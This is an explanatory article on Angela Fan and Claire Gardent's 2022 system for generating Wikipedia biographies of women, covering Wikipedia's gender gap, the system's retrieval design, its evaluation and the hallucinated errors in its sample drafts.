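# Angela Fan and Claire Gardent's research on gender bias in generated Wikipedia biographies

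## Wikipedia's shortage of biographies of women and the attempts to fix it before 2022

Angela Fan and Claire Gardent are computer scientists who built a system that searches the web for information about a person and drafts a full Wikipedia-style biography, with citations. Fan was then a researcher at Facebook AI Research (later Meta AI) and a doctoral student in Nancy, France, supervised by Gardent. In *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies*, Fan and Gardent (2022) tested the system on 1,527 biographies of women. These drafts were worse than the system's drafts of biographies in general, and Fan and Gardent traced much of the difference to the web, which had less usable evidence about the women. The paper appears in the ACL 2022 proceedings as *Generating Biographies on Wikipedia*.

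The shortage was well known by then. In *Their stories should be celebrated* (2022), Meta AI's post announcing the system, Fan wrote that women were the subjects of about 20% of biographies on English Wikipedia and made up 15% of Wikipedia's editors. Huq and Ciampaglia's *Survival of the Notable* (2024) found a very slightly lower share of biographies, 19.8%, or 390,962 of the 1,975,779 in a dataset that ran to November 2023. Women made up 24.9% of the living subjects but only 11.9% of those born before 1907.

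Nobody knows what the share of women would be if Wikipedia had an article on everyone who met its standards, so we can't tell from the 20% figure how much of the gap editors cause rather than inherit. There is some evidence that editors add to it. Fan noted that women are more likely than men to write about women, and few editors are women. Huq and Ciampaglia also cite work by Wagner and colleagues, who roughly measured people's prominence by the number of language editions covering them and the number of Google results. The women on Wikipedia were somewhat more prominent than the men on these measures, as one would expect if women had to be more prominent to get an article. Both measures are crude. For example, a large number of search results may include few reliable sources.

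### Notability and the Donna Strickland case

Wikipedia's test for whether a person may have an article is called notability. It depends mainly on substantial coverage in several reliable, published sources that are independent of the person, such as a newspaper profile rather than a page on an employer's website. The University of Edinburgh's *Creating Secondary Sources to Support Diversity on Wikipedia*, a guide for new contributors, puts the requirement at three or four reliable secondary sources. The rule keeps out a lot of self-promotion, but it also makes it harder to write about people whom past journalists and historians overlooked. If the newspapers of the 1930s ignored a chemist, an editor today has little to cite, however good the chemist's work was.

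The best-known example is Donna Strickland, a Canadian laser physicist who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physics and had no Wikipedia article when the committee announced it. Gérard Mourou, who shared the prize with her for the same work, had had one since 2005. A new user had drafted an article about Strickland in March 2018, but a volunteer reviewer turned it down that May. The reviewer later explained in *Strickland incident* (Bradv, 2018) that none of the draft's sources was independent of her. They were a 1985 paper by Strickland and Mourou, a biography from the Optical Society, of which she had been president, and a staff page at the University of Waterloo, where she worked. The draft's author never returned, and the draft sat unnoticed for more than four months. An editor created a new article within 90 minutes of the prize announcement, not "days after" as Fan wrote in the Meta AI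 post.

Fan and Gardent present Strickland as an example of a person about whom the web held too little information, but Bradv's account shows that missing coverage was only part of the obstacle. The draft's contributor was also new and did not know which sources would count. Bradv judged the sources in the draft, as the review procedure allowed, and later wished he had spent a few more minutes looking for others. Some senior administrators told him that the draft did not even need independent sources, because a separate guideline for academics accepts fellows of major scholarly societies, and Strickland was one.

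It was not unusual for a laureate to have no article. Wiki Education's *Help ensure women like Donna Strickland are represented on Wikipedia* (2018) reports that 12 of the 91 winners of Nobel science prizes since 2007, including Strickland, got their articles only after the announcement. Katherine Maher of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, responded to the press's criticism: "We can't write articles about what you don't cover."

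### Deletion

Any editor can nominate a published article for deletion, which opens a discussion of about a week on a page called Articles for Deletion. An administrator then closes the discussion by keeping the article, deleting it, merging it into another article or replacing it with a link to one.

Women were the subjects of 41% of the biographies nominated for deletion in April 2017, according to a study by the sociologist Francesca Tripodi. Fan gave this as the figure for 2017. In *Ms. Categorized*, Tripodi (2021) collected 22,174 nominated biographies from January 2017 to February 2020. Women's monthly share of the nominations was consistently above 25%, while their share of all Wikipedia biographies rose from 16.83% to 18.25%. The gap between the two shares is large, but smaller than the 41% suggests.

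Tripodi also found that editors kept roughly 25% of the women's biographies nominated for deletion and 17% of the men's. She treats a decision to keep as a sign that the nomination was a mistake, and concludes that editors more often misjudge women as non-notable. Her opening example is weaker than her statistics. An earlier page on Strickland, from March 2014, was nominated for "speedy deletion" within six minutes and soon deleted, which Tripodi presents as a judgement on Strickland's importance. According to Bradv, however, the deletion log lists the reason as blatant copyright violation.

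A more serious problem with comparing monthly shares is that some of the gap could come from the age of the articles. New articles are short and attract more nominations for deletion than old ones, and campaigns had recently added many articles about women. Huq and Ciampaglia therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. They measured the time from when an editor created a biography to when another editor nominated it for deletion. They counted a biography that nobody had nominated by 3 November 2023 as surviving up to that date.

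In their model, a biography's baseline risk of nomination at a given age is multiplied by exp(β) if the subject is a woman. They estimated β at 0.23, which means that a woman's biography not yet nominated has about a 26% higher risk than a man's of the same age. The estimate adjusts for whether the subject is living, dead or historical, and for how old Wikipedia was when the article appeared. Overall, editors nominated about 5.5% of the women's biographies in the dataset and 4.0% of the men's.

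Once biographies were nominated for deletion, however, editors deleted a smaller share of those about women (45.9%) than of those about men (52.4%), and they took longer to agree on deleting a woman's biography. About 20% of mergers and redirects involving women pointed to an article about a man, while fewer than 2% of those involving men pointed to an article about a woman.

All this fits Tripodi's reading that editors nominate notable women too hastily. It falls short of proof, because the model includes no measure of how well sourced each article was when its nomination came, and because volunteers who guard women's biographies may account for some of the rescues. A study of academics comes closer to testing whether editors apply the same standard to everyone. As CITAP's *“Too Soon” to Count?* summarises it, Mackenzie Lemieux, Rebecca Zhang and Tripodi found that a strong online presence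 predicted whether the page of a white male academic would survive. Women and people of colour were more likely to lose their pages even with an equal or greater presence. (CITAP is a research centre at the University of North Carolina.)

Deletion explains little of the numerical shortage, though. Huq and Ciampaglia count 9,432 women's biographies that editors deleted after a discussion, over more than twenty years. Restoring all of them would raise women's share of the total by less than half a percentage point. The count leaves out speedy deletions and people who gave up editing after losing an article. Even so, most of the missing biographies were probably never written.

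### Women in Red

Women in Red is a volunteer project to write those articles. The Wikipedia editors Roger Bamkin and Rosie Stephenson-Goodknight founded it in July 2015 in Mexico City at Wikimania, the annual conference of Wikipedia's contributors. On Wikipedia, a link to an article that does not exist yet is red and turns blue once somebody creates the page. Volunteers compile lists of women with red links and write the missing articles, alone or at edit-a-thons, day-long writing events where experienced editors teach newcomers.

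Tripodi attended 15 edit-a-thons for improving the coverage of women in 2016 and 2017, and her notes show how slow the work is. At one, about 15 volunteers faced a whiteboard listing 22 scientists who had no article. Newcomers had hoped to add hundreds of women and were dismayed to spend the whole day on part of one article. After publication, experienced editors add the new pages to their watchlists, and Women in Red runs a bot that alerts members when someone nominates one of the project's articles for deletion.

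Editors spend much of their time finding sources. Fan and Gardent report that the project's editors had named insufficient online evidence as a major challenge in writing about women. Tripodi's fieldwork helps to explain why. Editors most often cite web pages to establish notability, so an article about a woman whose career was covered mainly in print is hard to defend. One editor Tripodi interviewed had used archived newspapers to write about a radio pioneer. The article was flagged within a couple of hours, and the editor had to find more old newspapers to save it. Organisers got round the problem by holding edit-a-thons with libraries, whose staff brought in books and articles about the women on the list, material that a program limited to the web would lack.

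### How a program writes about a person

A text model is a program that builds up a passage by calculating which words are likely to come next, given the words so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text. After this step, called pretraining, the model can produce fluent sentences on almost any subject. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it for a shorter time on examples of a single task, such as writing encyclopedia entries.

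A model can generate fluent text that is false, because nothing in the procedure compares its sentences with a source. Given only the name of an obscure zoologist, it may output a birthplace and a doctorate that are typical of zoologists but wrong for this one. Generated content that the sources do not support is usually called hallucination.

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model source text to write from. The program first searches a collection of documents, which may be the web, and adds the passages that best match the request to the model's input. It can then cite the pages those passages came from. Retrieval tends to reduce hallucination but does not end it, because the model can still produce a phrase that no passage supports. The draft also suffers when the search returns little about a person, or returns pages about somebody else with the same name.

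### Earlier automatic systems

Attempts to generate Wikipedia-style biographies go back at least to 2008, when Fadi Biadsy and colleagues at Columbia University built a program that ranked sentences from existing documents and combined the highest-ranked ones. The sentences read well because people had written them, but the biographies could contain only what someone had already written.

Peter Liu and colleagues at Google went further in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (2018). Their system also began by extracting the most relevant text from web sources to make the material manageable, but then used a neural network to write new text from the extract. At its best, it produced several coherent paragraphs. Fan and Gardent regard this as the work closest to their own, and took their training data from WikiSum, the project's dataset of Wikipedia articles and matching web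 pages. They also note its limitations for their purpose: it searched by the subject's name alone, generated the whole article at once, and could not produce citations, which Wikipedia editors need to check a draft easily.

Quicksilver, a system from the company Primer, had a more practical aim. Primer's *Machine-Generated Knowledge Bases* (2018) describes training the system on 30,000 English Wikipedia articles about scientists and more than 3 million sentences from news reports about them. Primer then fed in the names and affiliations of 200,000 authors of scientific papers. Quicksilver picked out 40,000 people who had no article but had news coverage similar to that of scientists who did. It recorded the source of each statement and could generate a short summary of a person's work. Primer published 100 of these summaries as a sample.

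Quicksilver was a tool for finding scientists of either sex who were missing from Wikipedia. The examples The Register (2018) picked from the sample include John Noseworthy, the head of the Mayo Clinic; Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla; and the public health researcher Ami Zota. But volunteers used the tool, on loan from Primer, at three edit-a-thons on women in science.

The three events took place before Primer had finished the part of the system that writes text, so the volunteers were using Quicksilver to find names and sources. Jess Wade, a physicist who has written many Wikipedia biographies of women scientists, praised it for this in the World Economic Forum's *Here's how AI is shining a light on female scientists* (2018): "you don't have to trawl around to find missing names". When Primer's staff told Wade that the roboticist Joelle Pineau had no article, Wade created one within hours.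 Primer's account includes no case of an editor turning one of the generated summaries into an article.

Quicksilver's selection method was also limited because it missed anyone the press had ignored. It looked for people with about as much press coverage as those already on Wikipedia, which was a sensible way to find articles that editors could write immediately.

### Fan's route to the project

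Fan traces her own interest to a third-grade assignment to write an essay about a historical figure on whom the school library had a book. She wanted to write about Eleanor Roosevelt but had to settle for Theodore Roosevelt.

Fan had worked on gender bias and on retrieval separately before she combined them. With Emily Dinan and others, she co-wrote *Queens Are Powerful Too* (2019), on reducing gender bias in systems that generate dialogue, and a 2020 paper on classifying gender bias in text. Over the same years she worked on programs that use web pages to write long answers to questions. She also published a method, with Gardent and others, for condensing many documents into a graph of facts from which a model could write.

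The biography system first appears in Angela Fan's doctoral thesis, *Text Generation with and without Retrieval* (Fan, 2021), which she defended at the Université de Lorraine on 30 October 2021. The second half of the thesis covers systems that retrieve information, and the amount of material they search grows from chapter to chapter. The first system reads one web document to help people check a claim, and a later one is a dialogue system that draws on many Wikipedia articles. The system in Chapter 8 searches the open web to write a complete Wikipedia article. Fan chose biographies for this task to address the under-representation of women. Meta released the model and the set of 1,527 women's biographies on 30 March 2022.

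## How the 2022 system writes a biography, and how accurate it was

Fan and Gardent's system writes a biography one section at a time. For each section, it searches the web, selects about 40 sentences and writes the section from them. It then lists the pages the sentences came from and predicts the heading of the next section. The 2022 system is built on a text model from 2019. Current models write far better, so its error rates can't be used to judge how accurate an AI draft would be today.

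### From a name to a finished section

One of the published examples is Libbie Hyman (1888–1969), an American zoologist who wrote a six-volume reference work on invertebrates. The system starts with her name, one or more occupations and a section heading. The first heading is always "toplevel", a label for the introductory paragraph. The system generates the later headings, such as "Work", as it writes the biography.

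The system combines the name, occupations and heading into a search query. The occupations help because many people share a name, and Fan and Gardent give Jane Wang as an example. The heading helps because pages about a person's career may contain nothing about their personal life. The system searches Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and keeps only the text of up to 20 results. It ignores pages from Wikipedia, since the model could otherwise copy the article it was supposed to write.

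Twenty web pages usually hold far more text than the writing model, BART-Large, can process. BART accepts at most 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Fan and Gardent treat this as a limit of about 1,000 words. Models like BART compare every token in the input with every other, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the comparisons, and long inputs exhaust the computer's memory. Current models accept hundreds of times as much text, but the 2022 system had to choose which thousand words about Hyman to give BART. The baseline just takes the first 1,000 tokens in the search engine's order, so one long, irrelevant page at the top can fill the entire input.

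The full system chooses individual sentences from the web pages. A second text model, RoBERTa, turns the query and each sentence into vectors, which are lists of several hundred numbers that represent what the text is about. The system then scores each sentence by calculating its dot product with the query, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. With only two numbers per list, a query at (2, 1) would score 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 against a sentence at (3, 1), but 0 against a sentence at (−1, 2). The system gives BART the highest-scoring sentences, about 40 in total, along with the name, occupations and heading.

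BART then writes the section. Sections written independently might repeat each other, so the full system also has a memory, which uses a technique from an earlier model called Transformer-XL. The memory stores the numbers BART computed internally for the previous section, not a list of facts, and BART can use them when writing the next one. No step checks a new section against an old one.

Next, the system looks up which pages the selected sentences came from and cites those pages at the end of the section. Meta AI's project page, *Generating Biographies*, describes a citation after every sentence, but the published drafts have them only at the ends of sections. An editor checking a draft can tell from a citation that the page supplied some of BART's input, but not which statement the page supports, or whether it supports any of them. Finally, BART generates the heading of the next section,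 and the system runs a new search.

### Training

Fan and Gardent trained the system on 677,085 biographies from WikiSum, each paired with web pages about its subject. During training, BART received the selected sentences and predicted the real Wikipedia section word by word. When it gave the correct word a low probability, the training procedure adjusted the numbers inside BART to make that word more likely.

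The procedure also uses BART's errors to adjust RoBERTa, so sentences that help BART predict the real text tend to rank higher in future. The original retrieval-augmented generation system, by Patrick Lewis and colleagues, turned its documents into vectors once and left them fixed because it searched a very large collection. Fan and Gardent could keep updating their vectors because they search only a few pages for each person.

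This training rewards only resemblance to existing Wikipedia articles, so a sentence from a gossip site ranks as high as one from a university press if it is equally useful for predicting the article. Fan and Gardent acknowledge that the system cannot recognise when web pages are out of date, contradict each other or are wrong.

### The three automatic measures

ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with or without other words in between. In its usual form, the score is 2*L*/(*m* + *n*), where *L* is the number of words in that series and *m* and *n* are the lengths of the two texts. The result is then multiplied by 100.

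Suppose the reference biography contains "Smith was born in Leeds in 1883" and the draft contains "Smith was born in London in 1883". Six of the seven words match, so the draft scores 12/14, or about 86 out of 100, even though the birthplace is wrong. The sentence "A native of Leeds, Smith was born in 1883" is true but scores only 10/16, or about 63, because Leeds comes earlier in the sentence and the sentence is longer.

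Two-way entailment is closer to a test of meaning. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two sentences that entail each other mean the same thing. The score is the percentage of sentences in the draft that a separate model classifies as meaning the same as a sentence in the reference biography. If that model works properly, the sentence with the mistake about London does not count towards the score. The true sentence "Smith was born in Leeds" does not count either, because it leaves out the year.

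Named-entity coverage is the percentage of the people, places, organisations and other named things in the reference biography that also appear in the draft. It doesn't depend on what the draft says about them, so a draft that says Smith died in Leeds gets the same credit for Leeds as one that says Smith was born there.

All three measures compare the draft only with the reference biography. If the system finds a true and interesting fact that Wikipedia's editors left out, including it does not raise the score and may lower it.

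### What each part of the system added

The retrieval module and the memory both improved the drafts on every measure:

| Version | ROUGE-L | Two-way entailment | Named-entity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 17.4 | 15.8 | 21.9 |
| Baseline with retrieval module | 18.8 | 17.2 | 23.1 |
| Full system | 19.3 | 17.9 | 23.4 |

According to Fan's thesis, these scores are for the women's test set. The gain from retrieval is statistically significant, but more than four-fifths of the full system's sentences had no equivalent in the reference biographies, and its drafts included fewer than a quarter of the names in those biographies. Fan and Gardent give no human ratings for the baseline, so it's hard to tell whether an editor would notice a two-point improvement.

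The wording of the query mattered about as much as either part. In a separate test on development data, which researchers set aside for tuning a system, ROUGE-L was 19.6 when the query contained only the person's name, 19.8 with the occupation added and 21.4 with the section heading as well. The heading added 1.6 points, probably because it led the system to sentences on the right topic. Fan and Gardent suggest instead that the fuller query helps the system find the right person rather than someone with the same name, but the occupation, which is the part of the query that best distinguishes such people, added only 0.2 points.

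Writing section by section instead of all at once raised ROUGE-L from 14.4 to 15.9, again on development data. This is unsurprising, since each section gets its own 1,000 words of web evidence, while an article written all at once gets only 1,000 words in total. Fan and Gardent also tried taking sentences only from the most relevant page, which worked about as well as picking them from all the pages.

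### The human evaluation

The automatic measures can't show whether information in a draft is true when the reference biography lacks it, so Fan and Gardent also paid evaluators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, about $15 an hour to check the drafts. The evaluators worked through 100 sections of 200 to 500 words. They judged whether the information in each generated sentence appeared in the reference section, and whether it appeared in the web pages that the draft cited. They then judged whether the draft contained the information in each sentence of the reference section.

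The evaluators found that 68% of the information in the generated sections was not in the reference biography, and that 71% of the information in the reference biography was missing from the draft. They could confirm 17% of the added information from the web evidence.

The 17% appears to be a share of the added information, not of the whole text, because Fan's thesis introduces it by asking how much of the 68% is accurate. In that case the web evidence confirmed 0.17 × 68%, or about 12%, of the text. The reference biography contained another 32%. Together, the two sources supported about 44% of what the system wrote, and neither supported the remaining 56%. (If the 17% were a share of the whole text, the supported part would still be only 49%.)

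In Meta AI's post, Fan suggested that the 68% might be a good sign, because it could mean that the model was finding and combining new information rather than plagiarising, but added that it was difficult to know which information was accurate. The post does not mention the 17%, which is strong evidence against the hopeful interpretation. Even with the cited pages, the evaluators could not confirm most of what the system had added.

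Unsupported text is not necessarily false, though. Fan and Gardent give two explanations for the low overlap between the drafts and the reference biographies. The first is missing evidence. They checked 250 sentences from reference biographies by hand and found that about half of the information was not in the web evidence. The other half was at least partly there, but the retrieval module had not selected it. A better retrieval module could have recovered only some of this second half.

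The second explanation is that evaluators accepted a sentence only if all of it was supported. If the draft said a person was born "in Chicago in 1968" and the reference biography mentioned only Chicago, the whole sentence counted as new information. The system would therefore have scored higher if evaluators had counted individual facts. But the strict standard is reasonable for an encyclopedia, because an editor still has to find the one wrong date in an otherwise correct sentence, and that may be harder than spotting a paragraph of nonsense.

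The set-up of the evaluation may also have affected the results. Only one person judged each section, so there is no way to tell how often two evaluators would have disagreed. Fan and Gardent made each generated section the same length as its reference section so that length would not influence the evaluators, but a model that has to keep writing after using all its evidence is more likely to make things up. The evaluators also saw unusually long sections. The shortest had about 200 words, while the average in the women's test set is 132.

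### The sample drafts

The published samples range from mostly right to almost entirely wrong. The "Work" section for Hyman correctly says that she was an expert on the classification of invertebrates and wrote a six-volume reference work. Fan and Gardent mark part of the passage as hallucination, and the draft also gets the title slightly wrong, calling *The Invertebrates* "the invertebrate treatise". An introduction to the American musician and artist Phoebe Legere correctly includes her album *Heart of Love* and her appearance in an HBO documentary.

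The draft about the ornithologist Joan Paton is much worse. Its introduction gives her dates as about 1883 to 1962, but its career section says she joined the Royal Society of Edinburgh in 1964, retired in 1972 and died in London in 1984. The model got both death dates wrong. The subject was almost certainly Joan Paton (1916–2000), an Australian teacher and naturalist who was born in Sydney and studied at the University of Adelaide. The model wrote that she was born in London and had a Cambridge degree.

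The invented details are believable because many British naturalists went to Cambridge and became fellows of learned societies. The draft cites only three pages, which suggests that the system had found little about Paton. The system's memory did not prevent the contradiction between the two death dates, perhaps because the memory stores only the previous section and the introduction comes two sections before the career section.

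The introduction of the draft about Ashley McKenzie correctly identifies her as a Canadian film director whose first feature, *Werewolf*, came out in 2016, but it gives her birthplace as Montreal instead of Cape Breton Island. The next section gives her birthplace as London, and the section on her career describes her as a contestant in the 2006 series of *The X Factor*, a British television singing competition.

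The model appears to have merged the director with a contestant of the same name from Croydon, in south London. It also got the contestant's result wrong, since McKenzie leaves the competition in the first week in the draft, but the real contestant lasted until the fourth. The draft also describes McKenzie's father as a member of the Beatles, but the band never had a member of that name. This error is in the section on her personal life, which cites six web pages, more than any other section.

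## What the tests showed about biographies of women

Fan and Gardent compared drafts of women's biographies with drafts of biographies sampled at random from WikiSum, regardless of gender. The drafts about women scored lower. But the two sets differ in several ways besides gender, so the scores can't show how much of the gap is due to gender.

### The women's test set

The women's test set has 1,527 biographies in four groups: 808 women in science, 164 women in Asia, 136 women in Africa and a general group of 419. Fan and Gardent compiled almost 2,000 candidates from online lists, such as "Famous Women you should know", and from lists kept by Wikipedia editors, including Women in Red. They then kept only articles rated Good or Featured, the grades Wikipedia gives to articles that pass a review by other editors.

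Fan's thesis adds that this procedure found mainly white or Western women. Fan therefore used Women in Red's running list of new and improved articles for the Asian and African groups. Some of the "women in Asia" on it were European diplomats or missionaries who had spent a few years there, and Fan removed them by hand. The thesis does not mention a quality requirement for these two groups, although the paper describes one for the whole set. The groups may therefore differ in article quality as well as region.

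The web searches returned an average of 18.1 pages per woman, out of a maximum of 20, but this figure does not measure how useful the pages were.

Fan and Gardent designed the set to be difficult. They expected the system to fail when it couldn't find good evidence, and they chose women because Women in Red's editors had reported this problem. The set therefore tests retrieval in hard cases and isn't a representative sample of the women on Wikipedia.

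### The evidence gap

Fan and Gardent measured what share of the words in a biography also appeared in its web evidence. The overlap was 24.9% for the women's test set and 39.8% for WikiSum.

Fan and Gardent give no formula for the overlap. Both figures are surprisingly low, because a simple count should be raised by words like "the", "was" and "in", which make up a large part of any English text and appear on almost every web page. Perhaps they left out common words. Either way, 24.9% does not mean that the web held a quarter of the facts about these women.

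The way the WikiSum pages were collected is a bigger problem for the comparison. Liu and colleagues, who created the dataset, started with the pages each Wikipedia article cited. They added Google results, using the article's section titles as queries, and removed Wikipedia pages and close copies of the article. They kept only articles with at least one cited page they could download. The median article had two cited pages and 26 search results.

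Fan and Gardent appear to have used these pages as they were. If so, the WikiSum biographies came with some of the pages their editors had used as sources, while the women's biographies came only with search results. The overlap would then be higher for WikiSum even if the web covered both groups equally well.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the cited pages matter a great deal. Their model, which wrote the introductions of articles, scored 34.2 on ROUGE-L, a measure of matching wording, when it had both cited pages and search results, 22.6 with cited pages alone, and 2.8 with search results alone. The last score is so low that something else may have gone wrong, and the model was an older one, so these differences can't be used to correct Fan and Gardent's scores. But they show that the source of the pages could account for a large part of the evidence gap.

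The search queries may also have differed. Liu and colleagues used section titles in their web searches for the WikiSum project. Fan and Gardent write that the project used only the subject's name, but that describes how Liu and colleagues ranked paragraphs after collecting the pages. Fan and Gardent's system is also supposed to search with section headings, but they mention only names and occupations when describing how they built the women's test set.

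A direct comparison of men and women would avoid these problems. Fan states in her thesis that the web pages for men's biographies are more numerous, longer and more relevant, but she gives no figures. In *Generating Text from various sources into multiple languages*, slides from a later talk, Gardent lists "fewer documents" for women and gives their average as 18, but includes no figure for men or for WikiSum.

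### The scores by group

The full system scored higher than the baseline for every group, but it improved most on WikiSum. Fan and Gardent published the ROUGE-L scores in the first two columns below but did not calculate the gains or the gaps, which are differences between those scores.

| Biographies | Baseline | Full system | Gain | Gap to WikiSum, baseline | Gap to WikiSum, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
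| WikiSum | 19.0 | 21.8 | 2.8 | | |
| Women | 17.4 | 19.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Women in science | 18.2 | 19.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Women in Asia | 16.7 | 18.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Women in Africa | 16.4 | 17.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 4.5 |

The full system widened every gap in the table. For biographies of women in Africa, the gap grew from 2.6 to 4.5 points, because their score rose by only 0.9 while the score on WikiSum rose by 2.8.

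The likely reason is that better retrieval helps most where there is more to retrieve. For example, if the pages about a well-documented politician contain 60 useful sentences, 10 of them in the first 1,000 words, the baseline gets those 10, while a good retrieval module could pick out the best 40. If the pages about another politician contain only six useful sentences and the baseline already gets three, even a perfect retrieval module can add only three more.

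Fan and Gardent's observations about individual subjects fit this explanation. The system drew heavily on a few pages when they held most of a person's life story, and took a little from each page when many were partly relevant. It had the most trouble with people who had little written about them on the web. Fan and Gardent add that the press follows Olympic athletes closely, and that scientists in the United States are more likely than those elsewhere to have detailed personal websites.

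Fan and Gardent give the word overlap only for the women's test set as a whole, so readers cannot check whether the African group had the weakest evidence. The retrieval module learned to choose sentences from WikiSum's pages, so it may have worked less well on the women's pages because they were a different kind of page rather than because they contained less evidence.

The scores in the "Women" row are identical to Fan and Gardent's main results. The paper labels those only as results on "the test set", but the thesis assigns them to the women's test set. The row therefore appears to cover all 1,527 women, not just the general group of 419.

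If so, and if every biography counts equally, the general group's scores can be calculated from the others. For the full system, the calculation is (1,527 × 19.3 − 808 × 19.7 − 164 × 18.4 − 136 × 17.3) / 419, or about 19.5. The same calculation for the baseline gives about 16.5. The general group would have gained about 3 points, roughly as much as WikiSum, and its gap would have stayed about the same (2.5 points before and 2.3 after). Rounding in the published scores could shift each estimate by up to 0.3.

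Better retrieval probably did not widen the gap for every group of women. The general group seems to have benefited as much as the WikiSum subjects, perhaps because it included women from lists of famous names, who have more written about them online.

### Attempts to close the gap

Fan and Gardent tried to reduce the gap by fine-tuning the model on some of the other biographies in the women's test set and then testing it on the biographies of women in Asia and Africa. ROUGE-L rose from 16.7 to 17.3 for Asia and from 16.4 to 16.8 for Africa, an average of 0.5 points. The improvement was statistically significant, but Fan and Gardent acknowledge that it was small. The score on WikiSum fell from 19.0 to 18.9.

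It is unclear why the fine-tuning helped. Fan's thesis describes it as training on biographies of women, while the paper describes it as training on biographies with less reliable web evidence. The biographies fit both descriptions, and their web pages were also collected in the same way as those in the test. Fine-tuning on men's biographies with equally unreliable evidence would have helped to separate these explanations.

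It is also unclear which model Fan and Gardent fine-tuned. The starting scores, 19.0, 16.7 and 16.4, are labelled "Our Method" but are identical to the baseline's scores in the table above. The thesis repeats the numbers without an explanation. The full system scored 18.4 for Asia and 17.3 for Africa, higher than the fine-tuned model on both, so if they had started from the full system, fine-tuning would have made it worse. The simplest explanation is that they fine-tuned the baseline, in which case it is unknown whether fine-tuning would improve the full system.

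The other remedy, taking sentences only from the most relevant page, hardly changed the scores. Fan and Gardent had reasoned that only one site may have anything useful when most of the results are noise. They concluded that finding the right page is probably about as hard as finding the right sentences directly.

Both remedies can help the system make better use of the pages it has, but neither can supply a newspaper profile that nobody wrote or that exists only on paper.

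### Whether the scores show gender bias

In her thesis, Fan presents the lower scores for women as "model bias", meaning that a model produces worse biographies for some groups than for others. The paper discusses the same scores under the heading of unreliable retrieval. That is the safer interpretation, because lower scores on this set of women do not show that their gender was the cause.

This comparison may understate the gap between men and women, because only 70% of the biographies in WikiSum's test set are about men, according to the thesis. Presumably most of the others are about women. If those biographies of women also scored 19.3, the biographies of men would have to score about 22.9 to produce the average of 21.8, and the gap would be 3.6 points instead of 2.5.

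Comparing the biographies of men and women within WikiSum would have been much more informative than comparing the two sets, because Liu and colleagues had collected all the WikiSum pages in the same way. Fan must have had some information on the subjects' gender to calculate the 70%, so she and Gardent could have made this comparison, but neither the paper nor the thesis reports it.

The test sets also differ in their subjects' occupations. More than half of the women's set consists of scientists, while a random sample of Wikipedia biographies includes many athletes. An article about a footballer often opens with a standard sentence giving a birth date, a position and a club, which a model can imitate more easily than an account of a chemist's research. A model could therefore get higher ROUGE-L scores on WikiSum even if the evidence for both sets were equally good.

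The tests included no groups of Asian or African men, so the low scores for Asian and African women may partly reflect how little the English-language web contains about people from those regions. Fan and Gardent searched for sources and generated biographies only in English, and they acknowledge that the best sources on a person may be in another language. The groups of Asian and African women also came from lists of recent articles. Older articles are more likely to have been in the training data, which would make them easier to reproduce, and Fan and Gardent do not say whether they removed the test subjects from that data.

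Fan and Gardent report the results of the human evaluation only as overall percentages, so they can't be used to compare accuracy between groups of women. Evaluators' judgments that statements lacked support would have been better evidence of lower accuracy than a difference in ROUGE-L. A breakdown by group could have shown, for example, whether the share of unsupported statements was higher for women in Africa than for women in science.

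Fan and Gardent also did not measure biased wording in the drafts. They note that articles about women often say a lot about their husbands' careers, and that articles about actresses more often describe their looks. Fan's thesis also found unnecessary gendered words in existing biographies, such as "female scientist" for "scientist". In Meta AI's post, Fan wrote that bias in the training data "caused models to internalize such bias", which is plausible, but no published test of this system checked it. Biased wording can even raise a draft's ROUGE-L score. If the reference biography says "female scientist", a draft that repeats the phrase scores higher than one that leaves out "female".

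The study still gives good reason to doubt that such a system would work well for the people it was meant to help. Every woman in the test set already had a Wikipedia article, so editors had found enough sources to write about her. Women who have only a red link probably have less coverage on average, so the system would have even less to work from. The results also show that a better retrieval module can raise the average score while doing little for some groups, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss.

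### A matched comparison

Field, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, show how to make a fairer comparison. They studied articles written by people and paired each woman's article with the article about the most similar man, rather than comparing all women with all men. An American actress, for example, might be paired with an American actor.

They found these pairs using the categories that editors attach to articles. Rare categories count for more, because two people who share one, such as "American short story writers", are more alike than two who share only "Living people".

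Articles with many categories have more chances to match, so they would be chosen too often. Dividing a candidate's score by its number of categories overcorrects and favours articles with few categories. Field and colleagues therefore divided by 0.7 × 9.3 + 0.3 × *n*, where *n* is the candidate's number of categories and 9.3 is the average. For an article with 30 categories, the divisor is about 15.5 instead of 30. They discarded pairs with fewer than two categories in common.

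The method produced 64,828 pairs of living people, each with one cisgender (not transgender) woman and one cisgender man. The women's articles averaged 668.9 words, about 16% fewer than the men's 792.4. They also had fewer edits and were available in fewer languages. Several earlier studies that did not use matching had found that women's articles were longer, but Field and colleagues note that their study also differed in other ways, such as leaving out very short articles.

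Their results for Asian Americans show more clearly how an unmatched comparison can mislead. Before matching, articles about Asian Americans were longer on average (737.5 words) than those about other Americans whose articles had no category marking them as members of a racial minority (711.4 words). After matching, they were shorter, averaging 792.3 words compared with 854.1 for the comparison group.

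Matching left about 40% of the women out of the analysis because no man was similar enough to them. The women's articles were also about 18 months newer on average, which may explain some of the difference in length. Field and colleagues cannot tell whether editors wrote less about the women or had less to write about, because they matched people on categories but not on press coverage.

Fan and Gardent could have used the same approach by pairing each woman in their test set with a man of similar occupation, nationality and age, and collecting web pages for both with the same kind of search. If the overlap still differed, that would be much better evidence that the web covers women less well, and a difference in the scores would show how much this affects the drafts.

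Fang, Dinesh and colleagues (2024) later isolated gender differently, by changing one personal attribute at a time in the data a model uses to write a biography. Because the other facts stay the same, this can reveal whether a model writes differently about a woman, but it can't measure an evidence gap.

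## The case for AI-written drafts and what has happened since 2022

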